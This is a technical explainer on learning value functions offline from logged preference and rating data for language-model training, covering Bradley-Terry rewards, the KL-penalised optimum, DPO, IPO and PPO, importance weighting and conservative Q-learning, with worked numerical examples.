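# Off-policy value learning from logged preference data for offline policy optimisation

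## Learning from a fixed log: states, rewards and values

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and then usually on example answers to questions. The resulting model writes fluently but not always helpfully, so they train it further towards responses that people judge to be good. They commonly do this with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving rewards. In its usual form, the model writes new responses throughout training and a second model scores them. This takes a lot of memory and computation. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models in memory at once, plus new responses at every gradient step.

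Off-policy value learning from logged preference data trains a model on feedback that already exists. The log is a fixed dataset of prompts, responses and feedback. A developer fits a value function to the log and uses it to improve the model. The value function estimates how well a response will turn out, given the prompt and any part of the response written so far. A policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to responses, so a language model is a policy. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the logged responses, which may be an older model, a person or a mixture of the two. "Off-policy" means learning about one policy from responses that another policy produced.

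Two kinds of log are common. In the first, each entry holds a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the term offline preference optimisation for training on such triplets. In the second, each entry holds a prompt, a single response and a score, such as a user's thumbs-up. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* that single scored responses are far more plentiful than comparisons, because ordinary users produce them, while comparisons usually come from paid raters. They also assume that the behaviour policy is unknown, which is realistic for data collected over several versions of a product.

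### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

To speak of values at all, one has to say what the decisions are. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, set out the standard token-level version. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. The action $a_t$ is the next token. The transition just appends the token to the text, so the next state follows with certainty from the current state and the action. (This is unusually tidy for reinforcement learning. A robot's foot can slip, but a token stays where the model put it. The tidiness goes away once the model calls outside tools whose replies vary.)

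The reward usually comes only at the end, when the complete response $y$ to the prompt $x$ receives a score $r(x,y)$. Every earlier token has a reward of zero. Some developers also score intermediate reasoning steps. The return from a given position is the sum of rewards from there onwards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reducing the weight of later rewards. Developers commonly set $\gamma = 1$ for text, so if they score only the complete response, the return at every position equals the final score.

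Two kinds of value follow, and both depend on a policy $\pi$ that writes the rest of the response:

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{return} \mid s_t], \qquad Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{return} \mid s_t, a_t].$$

The state value $V$ is the expected return from the text so far, and the action value $Q$ is the expected return after adding a particular next token. The advantage, $A^\pi$, is the action value minus the state value. It measures how much better that token is than the policy's average choice. The superscript $\pi$ denotes the policy, which must be specified because the value of a text depends on which policy will finish it. For example, half a mathematical proof may have a high value if a strong model will finish it and almost none if a weak one will.

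The Bellman equation ties the value at one step to the value at the next. In the general form that Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give, an action value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the following state. With certain transitions, no discount and a reward only at the end, it shrinks to

$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) = \begin{cases} V^\pi(s_{t+1}) & \text{if the response continues,} \\ r(x,y) & \text{if } a_t \text{ ends it.} \end{cases}$$

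So the action value of a token is the state value of the text with that token added. A single model of $V$ is enough to score every token in a response by subtracting each value from the next.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses that differ in their first token, a better one with reward 1 and a worse one with reward 0. The behaviour policy produces each half the time, so the state value of the prompt is 0.5, the average reward in the log. The first token of the better response has action value 1 and advantage +0.5, and the first token of the worse one has action value 0 and advantage −0.5. All later tokens have advantage 0 because the first token already determines the reward, so the credit goes to the first token even though the reward is given at the last.

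A simpler view treats the whole response as one action. This is a contextual bandit, in which the prompt is the context and the episode ends once the policy has picked a response and received a reward. The action value of a response is then its reward, which leaves only the value of the prompt to estimate. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) frame learning from preferences this way in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. The standard pipeline mixes the two views somewhat awkwardly. As Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues point out, it learns a reward for whole responses and then optimises token by token with a value function.

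### Rewards from comparisons

A log of comparisons contains no rewards, only choices. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 which supposes that each response has a hidden score and that the chance of a rater preferring one response depends only on the gap between the scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

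In the two-response example the gap is 1, so raters would pick the better response about 73% of the time. To estimate scores from choices, a developer fits a reward model by maximum likelihood, minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the logged pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one.

This loss depends only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount $f(x)$ to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the penalised objective below. It does change the value function, because if both rewards in the example rise by 10, the prompt's value also rises by 10, and no comparison between the two responses could reveal the change. Comparisons within a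 prompt determine how its responses rank and how far apart their rewards are, but the prompt's own value is undetermined until someone chooses a zero point.

The model also strains at the extremes. If every rater prefers one response, the formula demands an infinite gap between the scores.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

A developer who simply maximised the learned reward would soon push the model into text unlike anything the reward model was trained on, where its scores mean little. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for leaving a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. The charge is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under the trained policy of the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. It is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise. For each prompt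 the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\tau > 0$ sets the price of departure. (Many papers write $\beta$ for the same quantity.)

This problem has an exact solution, and most of the methods for learning from a log start from it. Define

$$V^*(x) = \tau \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\tau}\big], \qquad \pi^*(y|x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - V^*(x)}{\tau}\right).$$

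The second expression is a proper probability distribution: no term is negative, and $V^*$ is exactly the constant that makes the terms sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two policies:

$$r(x,y) = V^*(x) + \tau\,\big[\log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big].$$

Put this into the objective in place of $r$. The reference policy appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels, which leaves

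$$J(\pi) = V^*(x) - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality). So the best policy is $\pi^*$, and the best achievable score is $V^*(x)$. The DPO paper gives this argument in an appendix, and *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) uses the same identity with the policy that generated the data as the reference.

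The last line also shows why $V^*$ can be called a value, as Richemond and colleagues call it, although most derivations treat it as a normalising constant. It is the highest reward that any policy can achieve from the prompt after subtracting the penalty. Values that include the penalty as well as the reward are known as soft values.

In the example, each response has reference probability 0.5, the rewards are 1 and 0, and $\tau = 1$, so $V^* = \log\big((e + 1)/2\big) = 0.62$. The optimal policy gives the better response probability $0.5 \times e^{0.38} = 0.73$ and the worse one 0.27. The table compares this policy with two alternatives.

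| Policy | Probability of the better response | Expected reward | KL penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Optimal policy | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Always the better response | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Always giving the better response comes last, because at this price certainty costs more than it earns. A lower price changes that. At $\tau = 0.1$ the soft value is 0.93 and the optimal policy almost never gives the worse response, while at $\tau = 10$ the soft value is 0.51, barely above the average. In general $V^*$ runs from the average reward under the reference policy, when departure is very expensive, to the best available reward, when it is nearly free. (That 0.73 is also the share of raters who prefer the better response is a coincidence of $\tau = 1$ and equal reference probabilities.)

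Much of the difficulty of learning values from a log comes from the gap between 0.5 and 0.62. The average of the logged rewards, which ordinary regression would find, is 0.5. That is the value of the behaviour policy, but the formula for $\pi^*$ needs $V^*$, the value of the best policy, which is 0.62. Using 0.5 in place of $V^*$ gives the two responses "probabilities" of 0.82 and 0.30, which add up to 1.13. The gap is wider if the behaviour policy picks the worse response more often than the reference policy does. If nine out of ten logged responses were the worse one, the average would drop to 0.1, but $V^*$ would still be 0.62 because it is defined using the reference policy, not the behaviour policy.

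The same structure holds token by token. With $Q^*(s,a)$ defined as the soft value of the text after adding the token (or the final reward, if the token ends the response), the soft Bellman equation is

$$V^*(s) = \tau \log \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{Q^*(s,a)/\tau}\big],$$

and the optimal policy multiplies each token's reference probability by $\exp\big((Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\tau\big)$. Multiplied along a response, these token probabilities give exactly the whole-response optimum. Ordinary advantages do not have this property. Zhang shows that a per-token step built from the advantages of the policy that generated the data matches the whole-response optimum only under a special condition, and that soft values recover it.

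### DPO, IPO and PPO in brief

Three algorithms are common in this field, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the classical one. In PPO, the current policy writes responses, a reward model scores them, a critic (a value model trained alongside the policy) turns the scores into advantages for each token, and a clipping rule limits how much one batch can change the policy.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, uses neither a reward model nor a critic. It takes the rearranged formula above, in which the reward equals $V^*(x)$ plus a log-ratio of policies, and substitutes it into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so $V^*(x)$ cancels, and DPO can train the policy directly on the logged pairs with a classification loss.

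Identity preference optimisation (IPO), from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, still learns from the logged pairs but drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and optimises the preference probabilities directly. It is meant to avoid the infinite-gap problem. When only a few people have compared a pair, a true preference of 80% can easily look unanimous, and the DPO optimum then gives the rejected response probability zero however high $\tau$ is.

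*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) notes that PPO trains on responses from the current policy, while DPO trains on static data collected beforehand, so DPO needs less compute but may explore less. People normally run the two algorithms this way, but they don't have to, so you can't tell from an algorithm's name whether a given training run was offline. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, for example, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) run both DPO and IPO online, with the current policy generating both responses in each pair and a trained preference model choosing between them.

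### Three settings that share the name "off-policy"

Researchers use "off-policy" for at least three different arrangements, which makes the term confusing. Levine and colleagues apply it to any method that can use data from a policy other than the current one, including methods that keep collecting data. Wang and colleagues classify responses from the previous version of the model as "on-policy", while Zhang describes training on responses from slightly old versions as off-policy by construction.

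Strictly offline training uses only logged responses and never generates new ones. DPO on a downloaded preference dataset is a familiar example. Training is still strictly offline if a developer first samples responses from the reference policy and has people label them, as long as nothing is added to the log once training begins.

A developer can also train the value model offline, on the log, and then train the policy online. The policy generates new responses during training, and the value model supplies advantages for them or helps to choose among them. Results from this arrangement are weak evidence of what the log alone could have achieved, since the new responses may account for much of the outcome.

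In online training with older samples, the model keeps generating responses throughout, but each update may use responses from an earlier version of the model. PPO does this to a small degree by reusing a batch for several passes. Systems that train agents on long tasks do it much more. As Zhang describes, some machines continue generating with the last version they received while others update the model, so the data is always somewhat out of date. Even with no delay, a mismatch remains because generation software and training software compute slightly different probabilities from identical parameters. But new data keeps coming from recent versions of the model, so a response the model has newly come to favour will soon appear in the data with a reward.

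### Errors that a fixed log cannot correct

Levine and colleagues note that any off-policy algorithm can in principle run strictly offline, with its data store filled from the log and collection switched off, but they warn that many such methods fail. One reason is that no algorithm can discover a kind of good response that neither the log nor the model's existing knowledge points to. A separate body of theory addresses how much the log must contain. A subtler reason is that improvement requires answers to "what if" questions. A policy that beats the behaviour policy must do something different from what the log records, and the estimates are least reliable where it does.

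Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistake extrapolation error, in which the value model assigns unrealistic values to actions missing from its data. Maximisation makes this worse, because a policy that seeks high values will favour overestimated actions. Their experiments used a simulated one-legged hopping robot. In one, two agents trained with the same algorithm on the same stream of data, but only one of them had collected it. The other agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable. An agent trained on a million steps of expert data drifted towards actions the expert never took and failed to learn. An agent that collects its own data can try an action it overestimates, observe the poor result and lower the estimate, but an agent learning from a fixed log cannot test its estimates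 this way.

These were continuous-control tasks, and the algorithm fitted its values to targets containing other value estimates (bootstrapping), so errors compounded. A method that fits values only to the logged final rewards avoids this compounding, but it can still overestimate responses missing from the log. Suppose the running example also had a third response, absent from the log, with reference probability 0.01 and true reward 0, while the other two had probability 0.495 each. If the fitted model guesses a reward of 5 for the third response, then with $\tau = 1$ the formula for the optimal policy gives it a probability of 0.45. The true expected reward falls to 0.40, below the 0.495 that the reference policy earned before any training. This happens despite the KL penalty, because a large enough error in the estimated reward outweighs it. Sampling the third response once and scoring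 it with its true reward would have revealed the error.

DPO and IPO query no separate reward or value model, but they are still vulnerable to errors outside the logged data. Calandriello and colleagues note that offline preference training can produce bad policies that favour responses outside the data yet have a low loss, because the loss is computed only on logged pairs. Generating new responses does not automatically help. If their only scores come from a value model fitted once to the old log and then frozen, that model's errors remain. Correcting an error requires a new reward for the response in question.

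Errors can also compound over the length of a response. Levine and colleagues describe this for imitation learning, in the favourable case where every state in the log is labelled with the correct action. A policy with error rate $\epsilon$ per step can still make a number of mistakes that grows as $H^2\epsilon$ over $H$ steps, compared with $H\epsilon$ when the learner can visit new states and receive labels there. One wrong step leads to a state unlike those in the log, where further mistakes become likely. For a language model, $H$ is the number of tokens, and a response of ordinary length has hundreds, so the difference can be large. This is a worst case, and a model trained on varied text may recover from an odd token better than the bound implies.

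## Turning logged feedback into targets for a value function

To fit a value function, a developer needs a target for it to predict at every token in every logged response. People almost never supply these targets. They click thumbs up or down, pick the better of two responses, or score a finished response, and the developer has to derive a target for each earlier token from that one judgement.

### What to log, and what it costs

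Pairs are the most expensive kind of feedback. A rater doesn't need a scale to compare two responses, but has to read both, and Richemond and colleagues argue that the job gets harder as models improve, because two strong responses are difficult to tell apart. A thumbs-up costs the developer almost nothing, but it carries only one bit, and two users may click it at quite different levels of satisfaction. Scalar scores carry more information but require raters to share a scale. In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a value model on scalar scores from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which several models answer each prompt.

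A program can often rate responses to mathematics and code problems. In *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled 20 responses to each training problem and marked each one right or wrong. Most problems had far more of one mark than the other. A problem with twenty failures yields no right-wrong pairs, so a log of pairs would omit it. A log of individual ratings would record each failure as a zero, and the twenty zeros would show that the problem is too hard for this model, which is what a value function should predict.

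*Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes feedback logs of user clicks on generated text. Each entry contains the context, the action the system took, the text it produced and the reward. The log has a reward only for the text the user saw, so we don't know how the same user would have responded to a different text.

For value learning, the log should hold the full prompt, including earlier turns and any hidden instructions, and the full response as the exact tokens the model produced, since retokenizing saved text can give a different sequence. It should also record the source model and version, and the probability the model gave each token. Importance weights, described below, need those probabilities, and a developer can't recompute them after losing access to the model. The log should also include the sampling settings. Ji and colleagues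 generated their data at temperature 0.9 from the 16 most likely tokens at each step, so the model's raw probabilities don't match the distribution they sampled from.

### What pairs leave undetermined

Comparisons within a prompt don't fix the zero point of its rewards. If $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$, then

$$V'(s) = V(s) + c(x)$$

for the prompt and for every partial response to it. Ordinary and soft values both shift this way. Suppose two responses to one prompt deserve 9 and 8, and two responses to another deserve 2 and 1. The gap is 1 in both cases, so a log of pairs contains no sign that the first prompt's value should be 7 points higher.

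The offset $c(x)$ often does no harm, because an advantage is a difference between values for the same prompt and the offset cancels. But it may not cancel when the reward and the value come from different fits. If the value model's zero point for a prompt is 10 points too high relative to the reward model's, the estimated advantage of every response to that prompt is 10 points too low, including that of the best response. The offset also matters when a developer compares scores across prompts, for instance to decide which logged responses to train on.

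Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much this prompt-level information helps data selection. They split a reward model's squared error on a group of responses to one prompt into the error in the differences within the group and the error in the group's mean. They then trained otherwise matched models with the correct means, with means shuffled between prompts, or with no mean term, and used each model to pick the top 30% of responses across 1,123 new prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the responses picked after training with the correct means had an average human rating 0.118 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those picked after training without the mean term. Yet the models trained without the mean term were slightly better at ranking responses within a prompt (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%). A model can therefore do better on a test of within-prompt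 ranking but be worse at selecting responses across prompts.

In their other experiment, they took six existing reward models and subtracted from each score the model's average score for that prompt, estimated on separate responses. This doesn't change the rankings within a prompt, but it lowered the quality of the selected responses for all six models. The three trained on pairs lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, and the three trained on ratings lost 0.07 to 0.15. If pairwise training had left the offsets random, removing them should have helped. Presumably a network that learns what bad answers look like gives them low scores even on prompts where all the answers are bad. The pairwise loss doesn't guarantee this, though, so a developer who relies on it should check it against some ratings.

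Comparing responses to different prompts would also link the offsets, leaving one unknown constant for the whole dataset. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, recommend such comparisons for a different reason. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so under their assumptions raters mislabel fewer comparisons. It is unclear whether raters can sensibly compare decent responses to very different prompts, such as a sonnet and an answer to a tax question.

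### Reward models and plain labels

Developers commonly convert a preference pair into numerical targets in one of two ways. They can fit a Bradley-Terry reward model and use it to score each response. Or they can skip the reward model and regress on labels of +1 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one.

When raters choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, fitting a reward model by maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters, according to the literature that *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reviews. A reward model can also score responses that no rater has seen. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual approach of fitting the reward model on a small set of comparisons, then using it to label a much larger log.

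Plain labels take less work, but each label depends on both the response and the one it was compared with. For example, suppose four responses to one prompt have true scores of 0 (bad), 1 (mediocre), 2 (good) and 3 (excellent), and raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. In one log, raters compare the bad response only with the mediocre one, and the good response only with the excellent one. In another, they compare every pair equally often.

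| Response | True score | Average label, fixed opponents | Average label, all opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | −0.46 | −0.71 |
| Mediocre | 1 | +0.46 | −0.25 |
| Good | 2 | −0.46 | +0.25 |
| Excellent | 3 | +0.46 | +0.71 |

With fixed opponents, regression on the labels scores the mediocre response well above the good one, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind only makes the model more confident in the mistake. A reward model may also get the order wrong, because no comparison connects the lower two responses with the upper two. But the true scores minimise its loss, so the loss doesn't favour the wrong order. When opponents vary, regression on the labels recovers the right order. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' account, in which labelling winners and losers separately teaches a model each response's overall chance of winning.

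Fixed opponents can arise in practice. If a company compares its old model's responses with one another, and later does the same for a better model, each model's labels average exactly zero, so the labels don't reflect the improvement. Similarly, if each prompt has one winning and one losing response, the average label for every prompt is zero, however good or bad the responses were.

Huang and colleagues tried both approaches with the same data and base model. The value model trained on reward-model scores ranked the better of two held-out responses higher 64% of the time, and the one trained on +1 and −1 labels did so 67% of the time. They call the results virtually identical. That seems fair for ranking, but the test would not detect whether a model's values for all responses to a prompt were too high or too low by the same amount, or whether it treated a slight difference in quality as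 a large one.

A reward that ranks finished responses correctly is enough for choosing among them, but not for learning values, because values are averages. Suppose one partial response leads to a final reward of 0 or 10 with equal chance, and another always leads to 4. Their values are 5 and 4. Taking the square root of every reward keeps all finished responses in order, but changes the values to 1.58 and 2, so the second partial response now has the higher value. Sun and colleagues argue that ranking is enough because any reward that preserves the true order leads to the same best response, but this argument doesn't extend to values.

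Developers often start the value model from the reward model when they have one, as *VinePPO* (2024) notes. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that this biases the value model. A reward model learns to score text only at the final token, so it tends to score text low just because it is unfinished, whereas a value model should predict the score the finished text will get.

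Gao and colleagues give an example of another way that rewarding individual steps can fail. A gamble wins 10% of the time and otherwise loses, while a safe choice always gives zero. In their small set of comparisons, the gamble wins three of the five times it appears. A reward model that spreads credit over the steps then scores the gamble above the safe choice, because the comparisons over-represent the wins. A language model takes this kind of gamble when it guesses an answer halfway through a proof. The remedy for a value function is to score finished responses and average the scores over a log in which lucky and unlucky guesses appear as often as the behaviour policy produced them.

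### From one final score to a target for every token

Suppose each logged response now has one final reward $R$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The prompt is "What is 17 × 3?", and the behaviour policy always writes "The answer is" followed by a single number, which is right 60% of the time. The true value under the behaviour policy is then 0.6 at the prompt and after each of the three opening words. A half-trained value model gives 0.40, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.80 at those four positions. The table shows the targets that a logged correct response would produce.

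| Text so far | Current estimate | One-step | Two-step | λ-return, λ = 0.5 | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| … The | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| … The answer | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| … The answer is | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Monte Carlo regression uses the final reward as the target everywhere, minimising

$$L(\phi) = \sum_t \big(V_\phi(s_t) - R\big)^2.$$

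Squared error is smallest at the average, so with enough data the fitted value approaches the behaviour policy's average reward from each position. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes this target as unbiased but potentially high in variance. In the example, the target averages 0.6 but is always 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.49. An average over 100 responses would typically be off by about 0.05. Most logs have only a few responses per prompt, so the network has to average over similar prompts instead. A 300-token response helps less than its length suggests, because all 300 targets repeat one outcome.

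One-step temporal-difference (TD) learning uses the model's own estimate at the next position, $V(s_{t+1})$, as the target for every token except the last, where the target is the reward. The developer holds the target fixed while computing the gradient. At the prompt, the target is 0.50 whether the answer turns out right or wrong, so its variance is zero, but it has the same 0.1 error as the estimate. If each pass over the data uses estimates from the previous pass, information about the reward also moves back only one token per pass.

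An $n$-step target uses $V(s_{t+n})$, or the reward if the response ends sooner. A larger $n$ usually reduces bias and increases variance, though not at every position. At the prompt, the two-step target of 0.30 is worse than the one-step target because it uses a worse value estimate.

The λ-return blends targets of every length. The easiest way to compute it is backwards from the end:

$$G_t^\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\, G_{t+1}^\lambda,$$

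with $G^\lambda = R$ at the position before the last token. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the one-step target, and $\lambda = 1$ gives Monte Carlo. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the reward has a weight of only $0.5^3 = 0.125$ in the prompt's target. Over many right and wrong answers that target averages 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Nearly all the noise has gone, but the bias is as large as with the one-step target. Subtracting the current estimate from the λ-return gives generalised advantage estimation, the usual way of computing advantages in PPO.

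The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives 0.95 as a common default for λ with language models. With this setting, the final reward has a weight of only about 0.006 in the value target for a token 100 tokens before the end. Yuan and colleagues argue that the reward signal therefore hardly reaches the early tokens, and they recommend $\lambda = 1$ for value targets, keeping 0.95 for the policy's advantages. *VAPO* (2025) also uses $\lambda = 1$ for value targets. The remaining weight under λ = 0.95 goes to later value estimates, so nothing is lost if those are accurate, but they rarely are early in training.

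Bootstrapping also offers less here than in most reinforcement learning. In a game, many paths can lead to the same position, and TD learning can pool the outcomes that followed from all of them. A partial response can be reached by only one path, because the text is its own history. If a developer stored a separate value for every partial response and ran one-step TD to convergence on a fixed log, the result would equal the Monte Carlo average. Any lasting difference between the methods comes from how the network generalises and from stopping early. And since the reward arrives only at the end, there are no noisy intermediate rewards to smooth, as Yuan and colleagues also point out.

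The most direct offline evidence comes from Ji and colleagues, whose method (DQO) trains the policy and the value function together. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, they scored 64.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with $\lambda = 1$ (Monte Carlo returns) and 60.2% with $\lambda = 0.95$. On the harder MATH problems, the scores were 24.9% and 22.6%. The comparison is imperfect because their targets also subtract the KL penalty, and their printed formula for $\lambda < 1$ omits the extra weight on the complete return, so its weights add up to less than 1. If the code follows the formula, some of the drop comes from targets that are too small. Even so, Monte Carlo is the sensible default when there is a single final reward.

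### Whose value the log gives

Every target above estimates the value of the behaviour policy. This includes the one-step TD target, because the behaviour policy chose the next token it uses. In the arithmetic example, all four methods estimate a value of 0.6. If training produces a policy that is right 90% of the time, the value of the prompt under that policy is 0.9, but regression on these targets from the old log will still estimate 0.6.

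Ji and colleagues make the same point about their own loss. Its minimum is an average over the logged data, which matches the value they want only if the current policy produced that data.

When a log contains responses from several models, regression estimates the value at the prompt as an average over the mixture. Further into a response, the text so far helps identify which model wrote it, so the estimate drifts towards that model's value. The value may then rise between the first sentence and the third only because the style matches the stronger model's.

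### Importance weights and truncation

One correction is to reweight the log so that it resembles the trained policy's output. With $\mu$ for the behaviour policy, the importance weight of a response is

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\mu(a_t|s_t)},$$

and averaging $w \cdot R$ over the log estimates the trained policy's expected reward. In the arithmetic example, right answers have weight $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$ and wrong ones $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$. The weighted average is $0.6 \times 1.5 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.25 \times 0 = 0.9$, which is correct.

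This is unbiased as long as the behaviour policy gives nonzero probability to every response the trained policy might produce. Kiyohara and colleagues stress that in practice it is biased where the log lacks such responses and has severe variance where the weights are large.

With text, the weights can quickly become very large or very small because they multiply over tokens. Suppose the trained policy makes each token 2% more likely than the behaviour policy did, say 0.51 instead of 0.50. Over 200 tokens the weight is $1.02^{200} \approx 52$, and over 500 tokens it is about 20,000. If each token is instead 2% less likely, the weight over 200 tokens is about 0.018.

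In practice, ratios vary from token to token, and this variation alone is enough to make the estimate unreliable. Suppose each token's ratio is independently 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability. The average weight is exactly 1, but after 200 tokens the median weight is about 0.017 and the variance is about 2,550. Most responses then have almost no weight, and a handful dominate the estimate. Effective sample size, a standard diagnostic, measures how severe this imbalance is. Richemond and colleagues cite this variance as a reason to avoid importance weights altogether. They also assume the behaviour policy is unknown, so they could not have computed the weights anyway.

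The usual fix is truncation, which replaces $w$ with $\min(w, c)$ for some cap $c$. Ji and colleagues use $c = e \approx 2.72$ and multiply each response's squared error by the truncated weight. This prevents any single response from dominating, but it makes the estimate biased. For example, if the behaviour policy is right 10% of the time and the trained policy 90%, the correct weights are 9 for right answers and 0.11 for wrong ones, and weighted regression gives 0.9. With the cap, right answers get a weight of 2.72 instead of 9, and the regression gives 0.73. This is far better than the 0.1 that unweighted regression gives, but it is biased towards the behaviour policy's value.

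Long responses reach the cap easily. A 200-token response reaches the cap of 2.72 once its tokens are on average 0.5% more likely than before. Every response above the cap gets the same weight, whether its true weight is 3 or 3,000.

Some methods keep the ratios small in the first place, but each has a drawback. Kiyohara and colleagues, who train a policy to choose prompts for a frozen language model, compute the weights over neighbourhoods of similar sentences instead of individual prompts. This reduces the variance but adds some bias if similar sentences receive different rewards. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, redefine the action as the choice between the two responses in a pair. They assign each choice a logged probability of one half, so its weight cannot exceed 2. But the reward then applies to the choice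 within a pair, and provides no value for a partial response.

Truncated weights helped in Ji and colleagues' experiments. Removing them from the value loss alone lowered the MATH score from 24.9% to 22.3% and the GSM8K score from 64.5% to 63.5%. Removing them from the policy loss was worse, and no such run scored above 58.7% on GSM8K. The setting was favourable because the log came from the same model they then trained, so the ratios started near 1 and the behaviour policy's probabilities were available. An old log from several unknown models has neither advantage.

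## Learning values that improve on the logged behaviour

Regression on logged rewards gives the value of the behaviour policy, which can rank two choices the wrong way round. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, give the example of a model meant to write positive film reviews. Good reviews tend to start with "The movie was" and bad ones with "The movie wasn't", but the best also start with "The movie wasn't". Suppose every logged review with the first opening scores 0.6, while one in five with the second scores 1 and the rest score 0. The behaviour policy's values are then 0.6 and 0.2. A model that chooses the opening with the higher value writes "The movie was", even though it could score 1 by writing "The movie wasn't" and finishing the review as the best logged ones do.

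Single-step reinforcement learning fits the behaviour policy's value and then improves on it once. Multi-step methods also account for better choices later in the response, so their values describe a better policy than the one that generated the log.

### Why a maximum over tokens goes wrong

Q-learning is the classic multi-step method. Its target for the action value of a logged token is

$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1}, a),$$

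which uses the best next token instead of the one the behaviour policy chose. This needs no importance weights. As Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, the maximum estimates the value of always taking the best action, whichever policy collected the data.

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, but at most points the log contains only one of them, so the network has to extrapolate the values of the others. Suppose there are 50,000 tokens, all with a true value of 0.5, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.92, because selecting the maximum means selecting the token with the largest positive error. That estimate then enters the target for the previous token, where another maximum can add to the error.

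Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the maximum but push down the values of unlogged actions. Their method, CQL, adds a penalty to the usual squared error. In the version most relevant to text, the penalty at each position is

$$\alpha\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s_t,a)} - Q(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The first term is a soft maximum over all actions, so reducing it mostly lowers the highest values. The second term raises the value of the logged action $a_t$. Kumar and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is large enough, the average learned value of the policy's actions doesn't exceed the policy's true value. The values of individual actions can still be too high, especially for those common in the log, because the second term raises them.

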